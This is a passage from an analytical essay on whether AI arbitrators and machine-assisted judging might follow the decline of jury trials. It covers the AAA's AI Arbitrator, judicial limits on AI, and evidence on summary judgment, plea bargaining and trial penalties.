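McCormack thinks step two may be the most valuable. The program gives a party a summary of the claims, the evidence supporting each one and the law that applies, and the party is asked whether the summary is right. Research on courts has found that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily when they feel heard. As a judge in Michigan, McCormack saw many parties complain that a lower court had never ruled on one of their arguments, and she believes busy courts cannot offer this kind of check. Her argument is plausible and fits what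 Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found about hearings, though confirming a summary on a screen may not feel much like a hearing.

In the questions and answers on its *AI Arbitrator* page, the American Arbitration Association says that the program makes no decisions and that only the human arbitrator decides the case. But under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, validates and finalises. The second description fits the procedure better. The parties see neither the program's analysis of the key issues nor its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

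*The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter's essay that the American Arbitration Association published in May, addresses the suspicion that arbitrators will rubber-stamp these drafts. The writer prefers "not to be cynical" and expects arbitrators to be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. Perhaps they will be at first, but vigilance that depends on novelty is a poor guide to how carefully they will review the thousandth case. Evidence about how people review machine output would be more useful than optimism or cynicism.

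### Savings without awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has changed the savings it advertises for its AI arbitrator. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) gave a projection of 30 to 50 percent off the cost and 25 to 30 percent off the time. The AAA's own page now advertises 35 to 45 percent off the cost and 20 to 25 percent off the time. Yet the AAA told the reporter for Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, that would be a cut of 40 to 50 percent, about double the time saving on the AAA's page.

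These numbers cannot rest on much experience. *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?* (Maclachlan, 2026) quotes McCormack as saying in February 2026 that the system "has officially one case on its docket." *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that the system had not issued an award by March. The AAA calls its figures "early results", and the National Law Review article traces them to early testing. They may be right, but nobody outside the AAA has checked them against a body of finished cases.

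In the fee model, and in Vos's prediction that acceptance will quickly become automatic, people leave human judges once a machine is cheaper and faster. The AAA described its AI Arbitrator as both, but almost no businesses took it up in the first four months. Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree. That would make sense, because once a dispute has begun, the side that expects to lose often doesn't want a quick answer. If so, take-up will depend less on how litigants feel about machines than on whether companies write the AI Arbitrator into their contracts before any dispute arises. Quinn Emanuel also raises the opposite possibility, that parties will start requiring a human in their contracts.

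Four months is a short time to test an AI arbitrator. In *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the American Arbitration Association (AAA) promised to extend the tool to more industries, more types of dispute and larger claims in 2026. The National Law Review article names disputes between health insurers and medical providers as the next step, and Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) also forecast expansion later in the year. However, the AAA considers the tool unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts. This autumn it was still offering the tool only for two-party construction cases decided on documents.

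In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology. It takes one side's documents in a commercial or construction dispute and produces a simulated decision that binds nobody. A company could use it to decide whether to sue or what settlement to accept. The simulated decision would then influence how the dispute ended, although nobody had agreed to let a machine decide it, and the other side might never know about the simulation.

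McCormack also said in the podcast that if users want the AAA "to unplug the human", it can think about what that would look like.

### eBay and the "Arbitration State"

Defenders often cite eBay's dispute system, as Vos did. A buyer picks the problem from a list, such as an item that never arrived, and says what would resolve it. The software passes proposals between buyer and seller. If they cannot agree within a few days, either can ask eBay to decide, and eBay can enforce its decision by refunding the buyer and recovering the money from the seller.

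Many of the disputes that eBay's staff never handle end in agreement, with the software as a go-between, so they resemble settlements more than judgments. eBay also writes the rules, runs the market and controls the payment, so its decisions are easy to enforce, and sellers who depend on the site have little choice but to accept them.

In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus, a program that conducts an arbitration from start to finish. Two of the three run the start-up that sells it. All three expect private arbitration by machine to improve case by case and to "gradually subsume large swathes of formerly public litigation", though they agree with critics that nobody will ever replace the federal courts with a machine all at once. The government would be left with a smaller sphere, which a machine trained on billions of private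 cases might then manage too. They call the result the Arbitration State.

The article presents this as an improvement, though it is close to what the pessimists forecast. One of the three, Jack Kieffaber, had earlier imagined a system of machine-run statutes that would be perfectly predictable, and the article describes that predictability as "won at the total expense of humanity's role in justice." In a footnote, it calls this a good thing, at least for people who want judges to stick to the text of the law. In another, it recalls Kieffaber's warning that established powers could dominate new online worlds, and concedes that automated deciders make this more likely.

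Their evidence supports much less than they forecast. They claim to cut the cost of a dispute from 100,000 dollars to a flat 10,000. Yet in their worked example, a case worth just under 75,000 dollars, an efficient human arbitrator charges 500 dollars an hour for 21 hours, or 10,500 dollars, and they say the program could do the job for half of that. The example leaves out lawyers' and administrative fees, so the two comparisons measure different things, and the saving is tenfold only in the one with the higher starting cost. They also tested Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two ungrounded sources. These results are encouraging about its citations but are weaker support for their claim that the program performs as well as human arbitrators. That claim needs something like Volokh's blind comparison, run by people who are not selling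 the program.

The law may slow the adoption of AI arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and Gandall and colleagues read it as permitting AI arbitration. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement is questionable if no human signs off on the award. In January the California Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from handing their decisions to generative AI.

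### The comparison with plea bargaining

Defenders of plea bargaining once made a similar argument. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Plea Bargaining as Compromise* (1992) that a right is worth more to people who are free to trade it. A defendant who prefers a certain short sentence to the risk of a long one gains from the bargain, the prosecutor gains too, and a ban would hurt the defendant it was meant to protect. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar use a model to show, however, that defendants as a group can end up worse off even when each is right to accept the offer.

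Defenders of machine decisions can fairly reply that choosing the AI Arbitrator differs from accepting a plea offer. A plea offer is attractive because the prosecutor threatens something worse, whereas someone who turns down the AI Arbitrator gets the ordinary arbitration that the contract already provided for and loses only the savings. This reply holds as long as human arbitration stays available at about its current price and the person really had the choice.

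The second condition is the harder one to meet outside construction. National Law Review's *Mass Arbitration Is Not Slowing Down* (2026) explains that businesses have for decades put arbitration clauses into their contracts with customers and employees. The AAA expects the AI Arbitrator to handle consumer and employment disputes eventually, and its rules allow parties to agree in advance to use it. A company that has to pay most of the filing fee for each of several thousand claims would have good reason to specify the cheapest arbitrator available in its contracts, and its customers would then accept a machine's decision by ticking a box.

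Even a free choice can leave other people worse off. *Adjudication as a Private Good* (William Landes and Richard Posner, 1979) explains why. A public court settles a dispute and also produces a ruling that tells everyone else what the law is. Private judges have little reason to produce such rulings, because the strangers who would benefit don't pay for them. Suppose two firms save 8,000 dollars between them by going to a machine, but a public ruling on their contract would have saved 300 other pairs of firms 40 dollars per pair in legal advice. The two firms gain by choosing the machine, but the others miss out on 12,000 dollars in savings, so everyone together is 4,000 dollars worse off.

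Defenders can reply that most small cases never produced such rulings anyway. Nobody learns any law from a default judgment over a credit card debt, and the AAA's essayist, who calls the need for a human judge the "obvious bottleneck", is thinking of dockets clogged with small, simple cases. Volokh could go further. His machine judge writes opinions, so a public court that used one could publish more reasoned rulings than human judges have time for. Gandall and colleagues are untroubled because they want businesses and consumers to customise the law that binds them, which makes public rulings matter less.

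The first reply is convincing for debt claims and small building disputes. It gets weaker as claims get larger, because courts use sizable commercial cases to work out what new contract terms mean, and the AAA wants to move to larger claims next. Volokh's answer depends on publication, but arbitration is mostly confidential. A provider could publish its machine's awards with the names removed, though parties who pay for privacy might object. Machines also need decisions to learn from. The AI Arbitrator learned from awards written by human arbitrators, and if every construction dispute went to a machine, there would be no new human awards to correct it when building practices changed.

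## The view that the jury's decline is a poor guide to AI

Pessimists about AI in the courts and defenders of machine decisions disagree about the value of human judges, but both can accept that human judging might dwindle as trials did. A third group doubts that the history of the jury helps much in predicting what AI will do.

Some objections of this kind will not last. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite 2025), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. If such mistakes were the reason to expect courts to keep human judges, that reason would weaken as models improved. The objections that matter would hold even if a machine's rulings contained no errors.

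### From jurors to prosecutors and judges

As jury trials declined, power moved from jurors to other people. In cases that end in a guilty plea, a prosecutor chooses the charge, the defendant chooses to plead, usually on a lawyer's advice, and a judge passes sentence. In civil cases, either the parties settle or a judge rules based on written filings.

The objection's second premise is that handing a decision to a machine differs in kind from handing it to another person. Voters can remove an elected prosecutor, and a judge can reconsider a sentence. If both premises are right, the history of the trial contains no example of people giving up decisions entirely, which is what the pessimists fear.

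Supporters of the comparison can reply that it concerns how a role falls out of use, regardless of who gains the power. None of the five links in the chain depends on who decides the case afterwards. A dispute leaves the courtroom unused whether a program settles it or two lawyers settle it over the phone.

That is a good answer about the mechanism, but whether the mechanism starts may depend on who or what takes over the decisions. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human, according to Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Vos predicts nearly the opposite. Neither has evidence from litigants who had a real choice, though participants in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's experiment rated human proceedings as fairer. If Sumption is right, a machine court would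 have to offer larger savings before people moved to it.

AI would also take power from a different group than plea bargaining did. Plea bargaining took decisions from jurors and reduced the work of judges and prosecutors, who ran the courts where it spread. Jurors serve once and have no professional body, and most people never learn of the trials they might have helped decide. AI would take decisions from judges, who belong to a permanent profession and write many of their own rules. Judges have more reason and more power to resist than anyone had on the jurors' behalf.

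Replacing human judgment with AI also shifts some power to other people, as the jury's decline did, because people design, buy and adjust the machines. Satterthwaite warns that using AI concentrates power and often transfers it, mainly to a few countries and companies. She reports that AI tools in China monitor judges' decisions and give judges an incentive to conform to the model's output, which may increase political oversight of the courts. In Poland, a program that assigns cases at random gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw while others got few or none. The authorities have not published its source code, and a Warsaw court has referred the system to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

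So AI, too, might shift power from some people to others. But the jury's history may be a poor guide here because it is too reassuring. A defendant at least knows who the prosecutor is, whereas few litigants could name the person who set up the software.

### What a jury does besides finding facts

Another objection is that a jury does something no calculation can replace. Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, makes this argument in *AI is showing up in court cases*, using doubt as her example. An AI system can put a number on its uncertainty, but jurors have to ask what kind of uncertainty they feel, and whether it means that they should keep talking or that the prosecution has failed to prove its case.

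She draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traced the rule of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared to judge and punish because they believed those tasks belonged to God. Requiring all twelve jurors to agree raised the standard of evidence and let them share the moral burden of a conviction. On this account, a guilty verdict is partly a way for members of a community to take responsibility for punishing someone. Even a program that was always right could not take that responsibility. Juries also check the state, since they can refuse to convict and owe the government nothing.

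The objection then contrasts the jury with the professional judge:

1. Much of what a jury adds is moral and political, and it benefits the community more than the two sides in the case.
2. The two sides decide whether the case goes to a jury, and they have little reason to bear the cost of benefits that go to everyone else.
3. A judge mainly supplies a binding decision with reasons, which is what the two sides came to court to get.
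4. So the jury was unusually easy to lose, and its decline reveals little about what will happen to judges.

The first two premises are plausible, and they help explain why a right that so many Americans revere could fall out of use. But if the jury's special role made it vulnerable, trials without a jury should have declined less, and in the federal civil courts they declined even more steeply than jury trials. State courts give the objection a little more support, because the share of civil cases that went to a bench trial fell proportionally less between 1976 and 2002 than the share that went to a jury.

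Judges and their admirers also describe judging in terms very close to Chakravarti's. Sumption thinks a judge's work requires moral and emotional responses as well as logic. Some of the judges Satterthwaite consulted said that a criminal defendant's dignity depends on having a human determine guilt. Others feared that AI would limit their ability to act as a check on government. She quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which held in 2025 that people accept justice as legitimate because they believe "a fellow human has truly listened". If all this is true of judges, they differ from juries only in degree.

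The third premise is the biggest problem for the objection. If a machine can supply the binding decision and the reasons, the judge contributes only conscience, personal responsibility and independence from the government. Some of that matters to the parties, who may badly want a person to hear them. But much of it benefits other people, and the jury's history suggests that litigants will not give up much for such benefits. Better machines would therefore put judges in a position more like the one jurors were in.

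### A line drawn in advance

Plea bargaining spread before anyone had settled how much of the criminal justice system it should take over. By the time Justice Kennedy described "a system of pleas" in 2012, the courts depended on it. Judges, by contrast, have begun to set limits on AI while machine-made decisions are still rare. If a court never offers a machine's ruling, litigants cannot abandon the human judge one by one, even if each might have good reason to.

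The most detailed recent example is the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the senior judiciary of England and Wales published in October 2026. It came from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and Vos's successor as Master of the Rolls. The legal news site Legal Cheek quotes its central rules. No AI tool may decide a case's outcome or replace a judge's own reasoning and discretion. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for the result. One steering group controls the development, testing and use of all such tools.

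Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) adds that the courts are piloting AI for transcription and for summarising documents. The judges behind these limits are open to the technology. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports Birss's view that AI could transform justice. In 2023, Birss became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. He said then that he already knew the answer and could tell whether the program had got it right. In May, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he described giving finished judgments to the judiciary's own chatbot to check for inconsistencies, and hinted that letting it write rulings from scratch would go too far.

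Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, made the same distinction in June at the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Annual evidence session with the Lady Chief Justice* (2026). She wants AI "doing the laundry so judges can do the art". Her courts have a large backlog. At the end of 2025 the magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crime, had just under 380,000 open cases, 17 percent more than a year earlier. The Crown Court, which holds the jury trials, had just over 80,000, and more than 21,000 of them had been open for at least a year. Courts have scheduled some trials for 2029 and a few for 2030.

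One job she has in mind for AI is predicting which cases are ready for trial and, eventually, which will end without one. Court staff already make such guesses when they schedule hearings. The work is administrative, but it can influence how a case ends, because a defendant may think differently about pleading guilty if the trial is three years away rather than next month.

The Association of European Administrative Judges, whose members hear disputes between people and public authorities, insists in its *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (2025) that AI "shall never replace human judges" and should not provide a "simulacrum of decision-making". It also wants judges to help build the tools, partly because it expects other people to redesign the courts if judges do not. The association departs from the English position on responsibility by arguing that judges who use official AI tools cannot be liable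 for technical faults in them, and that using such tools should not raise questions of judicial ethics. That is fair to a judge who was given a bad program by a ministry, but it would also give the judge less reason to guard against trusting the program too much.

Satterthwaite makes the broadest claim. She thinks the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, which international human rights law already guarantees, requires access to a human judge. She includes small claims, because a small sum can mean a great deal to the person who is owed it. This is her reading of the law, and governments have not agreed to it. A Polish journal article, *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), finds the same requirement implicit in two human rights treaties and argues that it should become explicit. The need for explicit wording suggests that a court could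 easily read the treaties differently.

These limits vary in strength. The English statement is judicial policy for one jurisdiction, and the judiciary keeps it under review. It governs judges, so two companies could still take a dispute to a private AI arbitrator. The European judges' association and the Special Rapporteur can only persuade. Still, these limits together show that many senior judges already oppose machine-made decisions, before any large court system relies on them. This differs from the history of plea bargaining and makes the most direct route to a machine court less likely in the near future.

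The difference is smaller for machine-assisted decisions. A rule that a judge must review everything is itself a formal safeguard, and courts can keep the rule while the review becomes perfunctory. Satterthwaite, who wants to keep human judges, titles one section of her report "the myth of verification". She points out that AI saves time only if the judge does not have to repeat the machine's work.

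Suppose a judge needs 60 minutes to read a file and ten to read a machine's summary of it. The judge can be sure that the summary left out nothing important only by reading the file as well, which brings the total to 70 minutes, ten more than without AI. The court saves the 50 minutes it hoped for only if the judge does not check the summary against the file.

But some tasks are quick to check. Confirming that a cited case exists takes less time than finding the case, and Birss could quickly judge suggestions about his finished ruling because he had written it. The rule should work well for such tasks. It is weakest for summaries, and for recommendations made before the judge has formed a view. More accurate machines will not solve the problem and could make it worse, since a judge who has found no mistake in the last thousand summaries has little reason to check the next one carefully.

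Americans also set a rule in advance to protect the jury. Article III of the Constitution provides that the trial of all crimes, except in cases of impeachment, "shall be by Jury". A guilty plea does not break that rule, because it means there is no trial. Similarly, a court could keep a promise that a judge will approve every AI output even if approving came to mean just clicking a button.

### Change by open vote

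Nobody chose or voted for the decline of the trial, which happened one case at a time, but AI might enter the courts through legislation. Constitutions and statutes generally give judicial power to people who hold judicial office, and European data-protection and AI laws already restrict some automated decisions. A government that wanted a program to decide small claims would probably need its legislature's permission. Ministers would have to defend the plan, judges and lawyers could oppose it, and a later legislature could repeal it.

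A current example from England involves juries themselves. When Carr gave her evidence in June 2026, Parliament was considering the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which contained the government's plan to have judges alone try many cases that now go to a jury.

This objection is strong for machine-made decisions in public courts. If a legislature replaced judges with a program in one class of cases, the legislature would make the important choice, and a model built on the separate choices of litigants would not account for it. Cost and delay, the second link in the chain, might still influence the legislature, as they can influence litigants. Satterthwaite notes that Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and that many people there think a faster system is worth the risks of AI.

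Replacing human judges openly would not necessarily be slower or gentler than the jury's decline. Trials took decades to become rare, but a statute could remove human judges from a whole class of disputes on a single date. The jury's decline would then be a poor guide to how judges were replaced, but that would not reassure people who value human judges.

Legislatures are also unlikely to vote on most of the steps that matter. No one needs a new statute to give judges a summarising tool or to let them ask it for a first draft. In England and Wales those decisions go to the judiciary's steering group. Satterthwaite reports that some countries have begun to use or consider automated decisions, under a judge's supervision, for high-volume disputes such as air passengers' complaints. After some years of that, a government might propose removing the supervising judge, arguing that the judge almost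 never changes the result. The legislature would vote on that openly, but by then humans might be doing little of the judging.

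## Did free choices empty the courtroom, or did policy?

The comparison between vanishing trials and AI assumes that people chose to avoid trial because of its cost, delay and risk. But a case can also never reach trial because a judge ended it early or a prosecutor made going to trial too risky for the defendant. In both situations an official used power over someone, and anyone who forecasts AI's effects without accounting for that power will watch for the wrong warning signs.

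### Settlements or judges' rulings

American law students learn that 5 percent of cases go to trial and the other 95 percent settle. Hadfield (2004), in *Where have all the trials gone?*, doubted the second figure because cases also end when the plaintiff gives up, the defendant never answers or a judge rules before trial. She asked whether settlements or judges' rulings had replaced the missing trials.

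When a federal civil case closes, a clerk enters a code for how it ended. Hadfield checked these codes against the dockets, the running lists of filings and orders in each case. She drew random samples of cases that closed in 2000 and 2001, 400 for each of four codes and 200 for a fifth, and left out prisoners' petitions and government suits to recover student loans and overpaid benefits. The code "judgment on motion before trial" should mean that a judge decided the case, but that was true of only 31 percent of the cases under it. Another 28 percent had settled, and 28 percent were still unresolved, for example because they had moved to another court or were on hold. Because the categories overlap, Hadfield faults researchers who take the labels at face value, not the clerks.

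The older records are also misleading because one of their codes changed meaning. Until 1986, code 3 meant a dismissal of any kind, and from 1987 it meant only a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction. Taken literally, the records show dismissals for lack of jurisdiction falling from 48 percent to 1 percent between 1987 and 1992. Hadfield attributes this to clerks taking years to get used to the new codes.

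She could correct the figures for 2000 but not those for 1970, because the 1970 dockets exist only on paper. So she made the comparison twice, first using the 1970 records as they stand and then assuming they contain the same errors as the later ones. The shares below cover contested cases that reached a final result. Settlements include judgments whose terms the parties agreed on.

| How the case ended | 1970, as recorded | 1970, with the errors of 2000 | 2000, corrected |
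|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 73.1% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Judge's ruling without trial | 16.9% | 9.2% | 23.3% |
| Bench trial | 5.4% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Jury trial | 4.6% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

Settlements stayed about level in the first comparison and fell by six points in the second. In both, judges' rulings without trial grew by more than trials shrank. Bench trials fell the most, so part of the decline in trials may have come from judges making several rulings on paper instead of holding one hearing.

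Hadfield calls the assumption that the 1970 records are accurate "heroic" and regards all her conclusions as tentative until someone audits the paper files. The official trial rate fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2000, but in her first corrected comparison, which counts only contested cases with a final result, the rate fell by 54 percent. The difference is partly due to courts now closing many unfinished cases, which inflates the total used to calculate the official rate. But the number of federal civil trials has also fallen steeply since the mid-1980s, and a larger total of closed cases cannot explain that.

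If Hadfield is right, the precedent's third link is wrong for many civil cases. It says that each person who gives up a trial makes a reasonable choice, but a plaintiff who wanted a trial and lost on the written filings did not choose to give one up. Her opponent asked for that ruling and a judge granted it.

### What judges did before trial

Summary judgment is the best studied of these rulings. Burbank (2004), in *Vanishing Trials and Summary Judgment in Federal Civil Cases*, used studies of court files because published opinions give an unreliable count. He concluded that summary judgment plausibly ended about 1.8 percent of federal civil cases in 1960 and 7.7 percent in 2000, though the rate varied widely by court and type of case. The share of cases reaching trial fell by nearly ten percentage points over roughly the same period. Even if every additional summary judgment had replaced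 a trial, this would explain only about three-fifths of the fall. Some of those cases would surely have settled instead, and Hornby, a federal judge, writes in *Summary Judgment Without Illusions* that no one knows how many would have reached trial.

The count could also understate the effect. Conway (2016) argues that changes to summary judgment reduced trials by altering litigants' incentives. A plaintiff who fears losing at summary judgment may accept a smaller settlement, and the court's records will then show a settlement but no ruling.

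Many lawyers date the change to 1986, when three Supreme Court decisions made summary judgment easier to get. Cecil, Eyre and colleagues (2007), in *A Quarter-Century of Summary Judgment Practice in Six Federal District Courts*, tested this on the dockets of about 15,000 cases that closed between 1975 and 2000. They chose three of the six courts for their reputation for resisting summary judgment. After allowing for changes in the mix of cases, the share with at least one motion for summary judgment rose from 12 percent in 1975 to 17 percent in 1986, then leveled off at about 19 percent. They found no significant change in how often the motions succeeded.

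Most of the rise therefore came before the decisions that supposedly caused it. Cecil and colleagues suspect that earlier changes in court rules and in how judges managed their cases mattered more. Burns (2013) cites a study of six federal districts in which trials resolved twice as many cases as summary judgment in 1975. In 2000, summary judgment resolved three times as many cases as trials in those districts.

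Judith Resnik, a law professor, named the new style of management in *Managerial Judges* (1982). Judges who had once waited for lawyers to bring a case ready for trial were now supervising cases from the start. They set deadlines, met the lawyers in private and pressed them to settle. Resnik worried that judges did much of this off the record, without written reasons and with little chance of appeal.

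Nobody has a good estimate of how many trials this prevented, but it makes settlement counts harder to interpret. A party who settles after a judge spends an hour describing the weaknesses of her case is recorded as having chosen to settle, so even the 72 percent in Hadfield's table does not measure free choice.

A shortage of judges does not fully explain the decline either. Galanter's *The Decline of Trials in a Legalizing Society* reports that in 1925, the 32 judges of the Massachusetts Superior Court each took an average of 94 trials to a verdict. In 2000, the court had 82 judges, and they averaged seven. The job had clearly changed, although seven trials may represent more work than it seems because trials have grown longer and more complicated.

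### Did criminal cases crowd out civil ones?

In *A World Without Trials?* (2006), Galanter accepts that scarce courts, rising costs and long waits explain why the share of cases going to trial has been falling for more than a century, but he thinks they do not explain the steep drop in the number of trials after 1985. One possible cause is the growth of criminal cases, which have priority over civil ones. The Speedy Trial Act of 1974 requires a federal criminal trial to start within 70 days of the indictment, with exceptions. Around 1990, one commentator reported that judges in the federal district covering San Diego were spending half to two-thirds of their time on cocaine cases. If such cases had pushed civil trials off the calendar, civil litigants would have been settling because of delays created by drug policy.

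*Does Criminal Diversion Contribute to the Vanishing Civil Trial?* (Meixner and Diamond, 2013) tested this with federal data from 1996 to 2011. Meixner and Diamond reasoned that, if it were true, criminal trials should have increased as civil trials fell, or shortly before. For this comparison they counted every contested hearing with evidence, so their totals are higher than the official count of cases that reached trial.

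On that count, civil trials fell from 10,155 in 1997 to 5,830 in 2003, with no matching rise in criminal trials. Criminal proceedings including sentencing hearings fell slightly, from 10,426 in 1997 to 10,112 in 2004, then rose to 14,656 by 2011, as the number of civil trials was levelling off. This timing is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The theory did a little better on workload. The number of criminal defendants whose cases the courts closed rose by 60 percent between 1997 and 2011. The typical time from indictment to a plea or trial hardly changed, so the total days criminal cases spent at that stage rose from 1.04 million in 1996 to 1.87 million in 2011. But a case can stay open for a month without taking an hour of a judge's time, and Meixner and Diamond claim only "limited, potential support" for the theory. They could not test whether defendants who plead guilty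 on the eve of trial leave empty days in the calendar too late for the court to give them to a civil case.

### The price of a criminal trial

In criminal cases it is easier to see who set the penalty for going to trial. In 1973 a Kentucky prosecutor charged Paul Hayes with passing a forged cheque for $88.30, which carried two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty. If Hayes would not "save the court the inconvenience and necessity of a trial", the prosecutor would charge him as a habitual criminal, which meant a mandatory life sentence because Hayes had two earlier felony convictions. Hayes refused, was convicted at trial and received a life sentence.

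In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the sentence 5–4. The majority accepted that the state may not punish people for using a legal right, but saw no punishment here because Hayes had been free to accept or reject the offer.

The threat reduced that freedom, as a rough calculation shows. If Hayes cared only about his expected years in prison, and a conviction without the threat would have brought the maximum of ten years, then accepting five years was the better choice only if he thought his chance of conviction was above one in two. With the threat, counting a life sentence as 30 years, that threshold fell to one in six. Someone with a good defence could sensibly have pleaded guilty. Sentencing statutes gave prosecutors this leverage, because mandatory and minimum terms tie the punishment to the charge and the prosecutor picks the charge.

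Hayes's case is extreme, and the usual trial penalty is difficult to measure. Human Rights Watch reported in *An Offer You Can't Refuse* (2013) that federal drug offenders received an average of 16 years after a trial and five years and four months after a plea. That three-to-one ratio does not measure the trial penalty, because the two groups differ. People facing the most serious charges have the most reason to risk a trial, and many who plead also get shorter sentences for helping the prosecution. A raw comparison across all federal crimes would compare a trial group with many murder cases to a plea group with many immigration cases.

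Comparing people convicted of the same crime creates the opposite error. If Hayes had taken the offer, his five years would have counted as a sentence for forgery, and a researcher comparing forgery sentences would not have seen the life term he avoided.

Andrew Kim, in *Underestimating the Trial Penalty* (2014), compared similar federal defendants and found that those who lost at trial received sentences 64 percent longer than those who pleaded guilty. But *Is Pleading Really a Bargain?* (2011), David Abrams's study of Cook County, Illinois, also included defendants who won. It concluded that a defendant who wanted the shortest expected sentence would do substantially better by refusing to plead guilty.

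Both results can be true because they measure different things in different courts. Federal juries and judges convicted about 88 percent of the defendants they tried in the latest year. At that rate, if sentences are 64 percent longer after a trial conviction than after a plea, the average sentence for everyone who goes to trial is still about 44 percent longer, counting acquittals as zero. This assumes that people who now plead guilty would win as often as those who now go to trial. Federal defendants therefore have good reason to plead. The best estimates are evidence of a large trial penalty in federal court, but not of a uniform one across the country.

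Changes in sentencing law also match the timing of the decline in federal trials. According to Meixner and Diamond, the share of federal defendants pleading guilty stayed between 84 and 85 percent from 1984 to 1989. In January 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the new sentencing guidelines, which left judges much less discretion, and by 2001 the share had risen to 94 percent. Few people expected this, and in an early survey over 70 percent of judges said the guidelines had given defendants less reason to plead. The guidelines were not the only change in those years, and trials were already uncommon, but such a large rise in guilty pleas after decades of gradual decline in trials looks like a result of policy.

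In 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Criminal jury trials rose briefly that year, then kept falling. Removing one source of pressure to plead guilty did not bring trials back, but this was only a partial test because mandatory minimum sentences remained in force.

### How well the plea model holds up

In the plea model, a prosecutor who can try only a few people gets everyone to plead by choosing whom to threaten with trial. The model assumes that a trial is worse for the defendant than the plea offer. The federal estimates support this assumption, even after allowing for acquittals, but the Cook County study contradicts it.

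The assumption of a fixed number of trials looks weaker. Courts with fewer judges used to hold many more trials, so a state facing mass refusals could probably hold more than the model allows, and fewer defendants would escape. None of these studies tested whether defendants know who is next in line, the knowledge that makes the threat so efficient in the model.

The model understates the pressure on defendants in one respect. It treats the sentence after trial as fixed, whereas Hayes's prosecutor could raise it from ten years to life. Prosecutors benefit from the collective trap that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar described, and they can worsen it by threatening a longer sentence.

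Defendants and litigants did make choices, but officials shaped the consequences of those choices, and in many civil cases a judge ended the matter regardless of what one side wanted. This weakens the idea that individual decisions alone caused the decline in trials. Mediation and similar methods, the most obvious voluntary alternative, also seem to have contributed little. Meixner and Diamond note Galanter's view that these methods cannot account for much of the decline, because trials fell almost everywhere and too few people used them.

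### Who could make a human judge expensive

Cheap, quick machines would probably not be enough for AI to follow the same course. Someone would also need the power to make a human decision costly, or to deny one to people who wanted it. Courts, agencies and companies have that power to different degrees.

A public court could use fees, but it rarely controls them alone. Congress sets the basic fee for filing a federal civil case, and it is the same whether the case ends in a dismissal or a month-long trial. A federal court could not charge extra for a human judge without a change in the law. Governments have more control over fees. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to 1,200 pounds for taking a claim to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down four years later, in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*, because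 they effectively kept people from getting justice.

Waiting time is easier to use. Legislatures decide how many judges to pay for, and courts decide which cases to hear first. If a court offered a machine's ruling the next day and let the queue for a judge grow to two years, choosing the judge could cost people money even if the court charged no fee. A builder who is owed 10,000 dollars and borrows at 20 percent a year would lose 4,400 dollars by waiting, unless the court awarded interest. Nobody would have to intend this, since a queue can grow through neglect. But if the machine's ruling required both sides' consent, as the AI Arbitrator does, the customer who owes the money could refuse.

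Judges could also reduce the number of hearings without putting a price on them. Reading long filings takes time, which limits how many cases a judge can decide on paper. If AI made that work faster, judges could grant more summary judgments, and the trend in Hadfield's figures could continue even if no litigant chose a machine. Judges would need no new power to do this, as long as their own rules allowed them to use the AI.

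An agency that pays benefits is closer to the prosecutor's position because it is a party to the dispute and also runs the first stages of the process. American disability claimants have a statutory right to a hearing, which the agency cannot abolish or charge for. But it can make the hearing slow, since it manages the staff who hold hearings. It could put more pressure on claimants if the law let it make appeals risky. For example, a program could offer a claimant 70 percent of the benefit she had asked for if she did not appeal, and she could lose all of it if she did. This would effectively be a trial penalty. A legislature or a court could forbid such an offer, and whether an agency may make one would depend on the statute for each benefit.

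The power is clearest where a company writes an arbitration clause into its customers' contracts. The company could provide a machine's decision for free and require customers to pay 1,500 dollars for a human arbitrator. A customer with a 900-dollar claim would then have a right to a human arbitrator but no sensible reason to use it, because the fee would exceed the claim.

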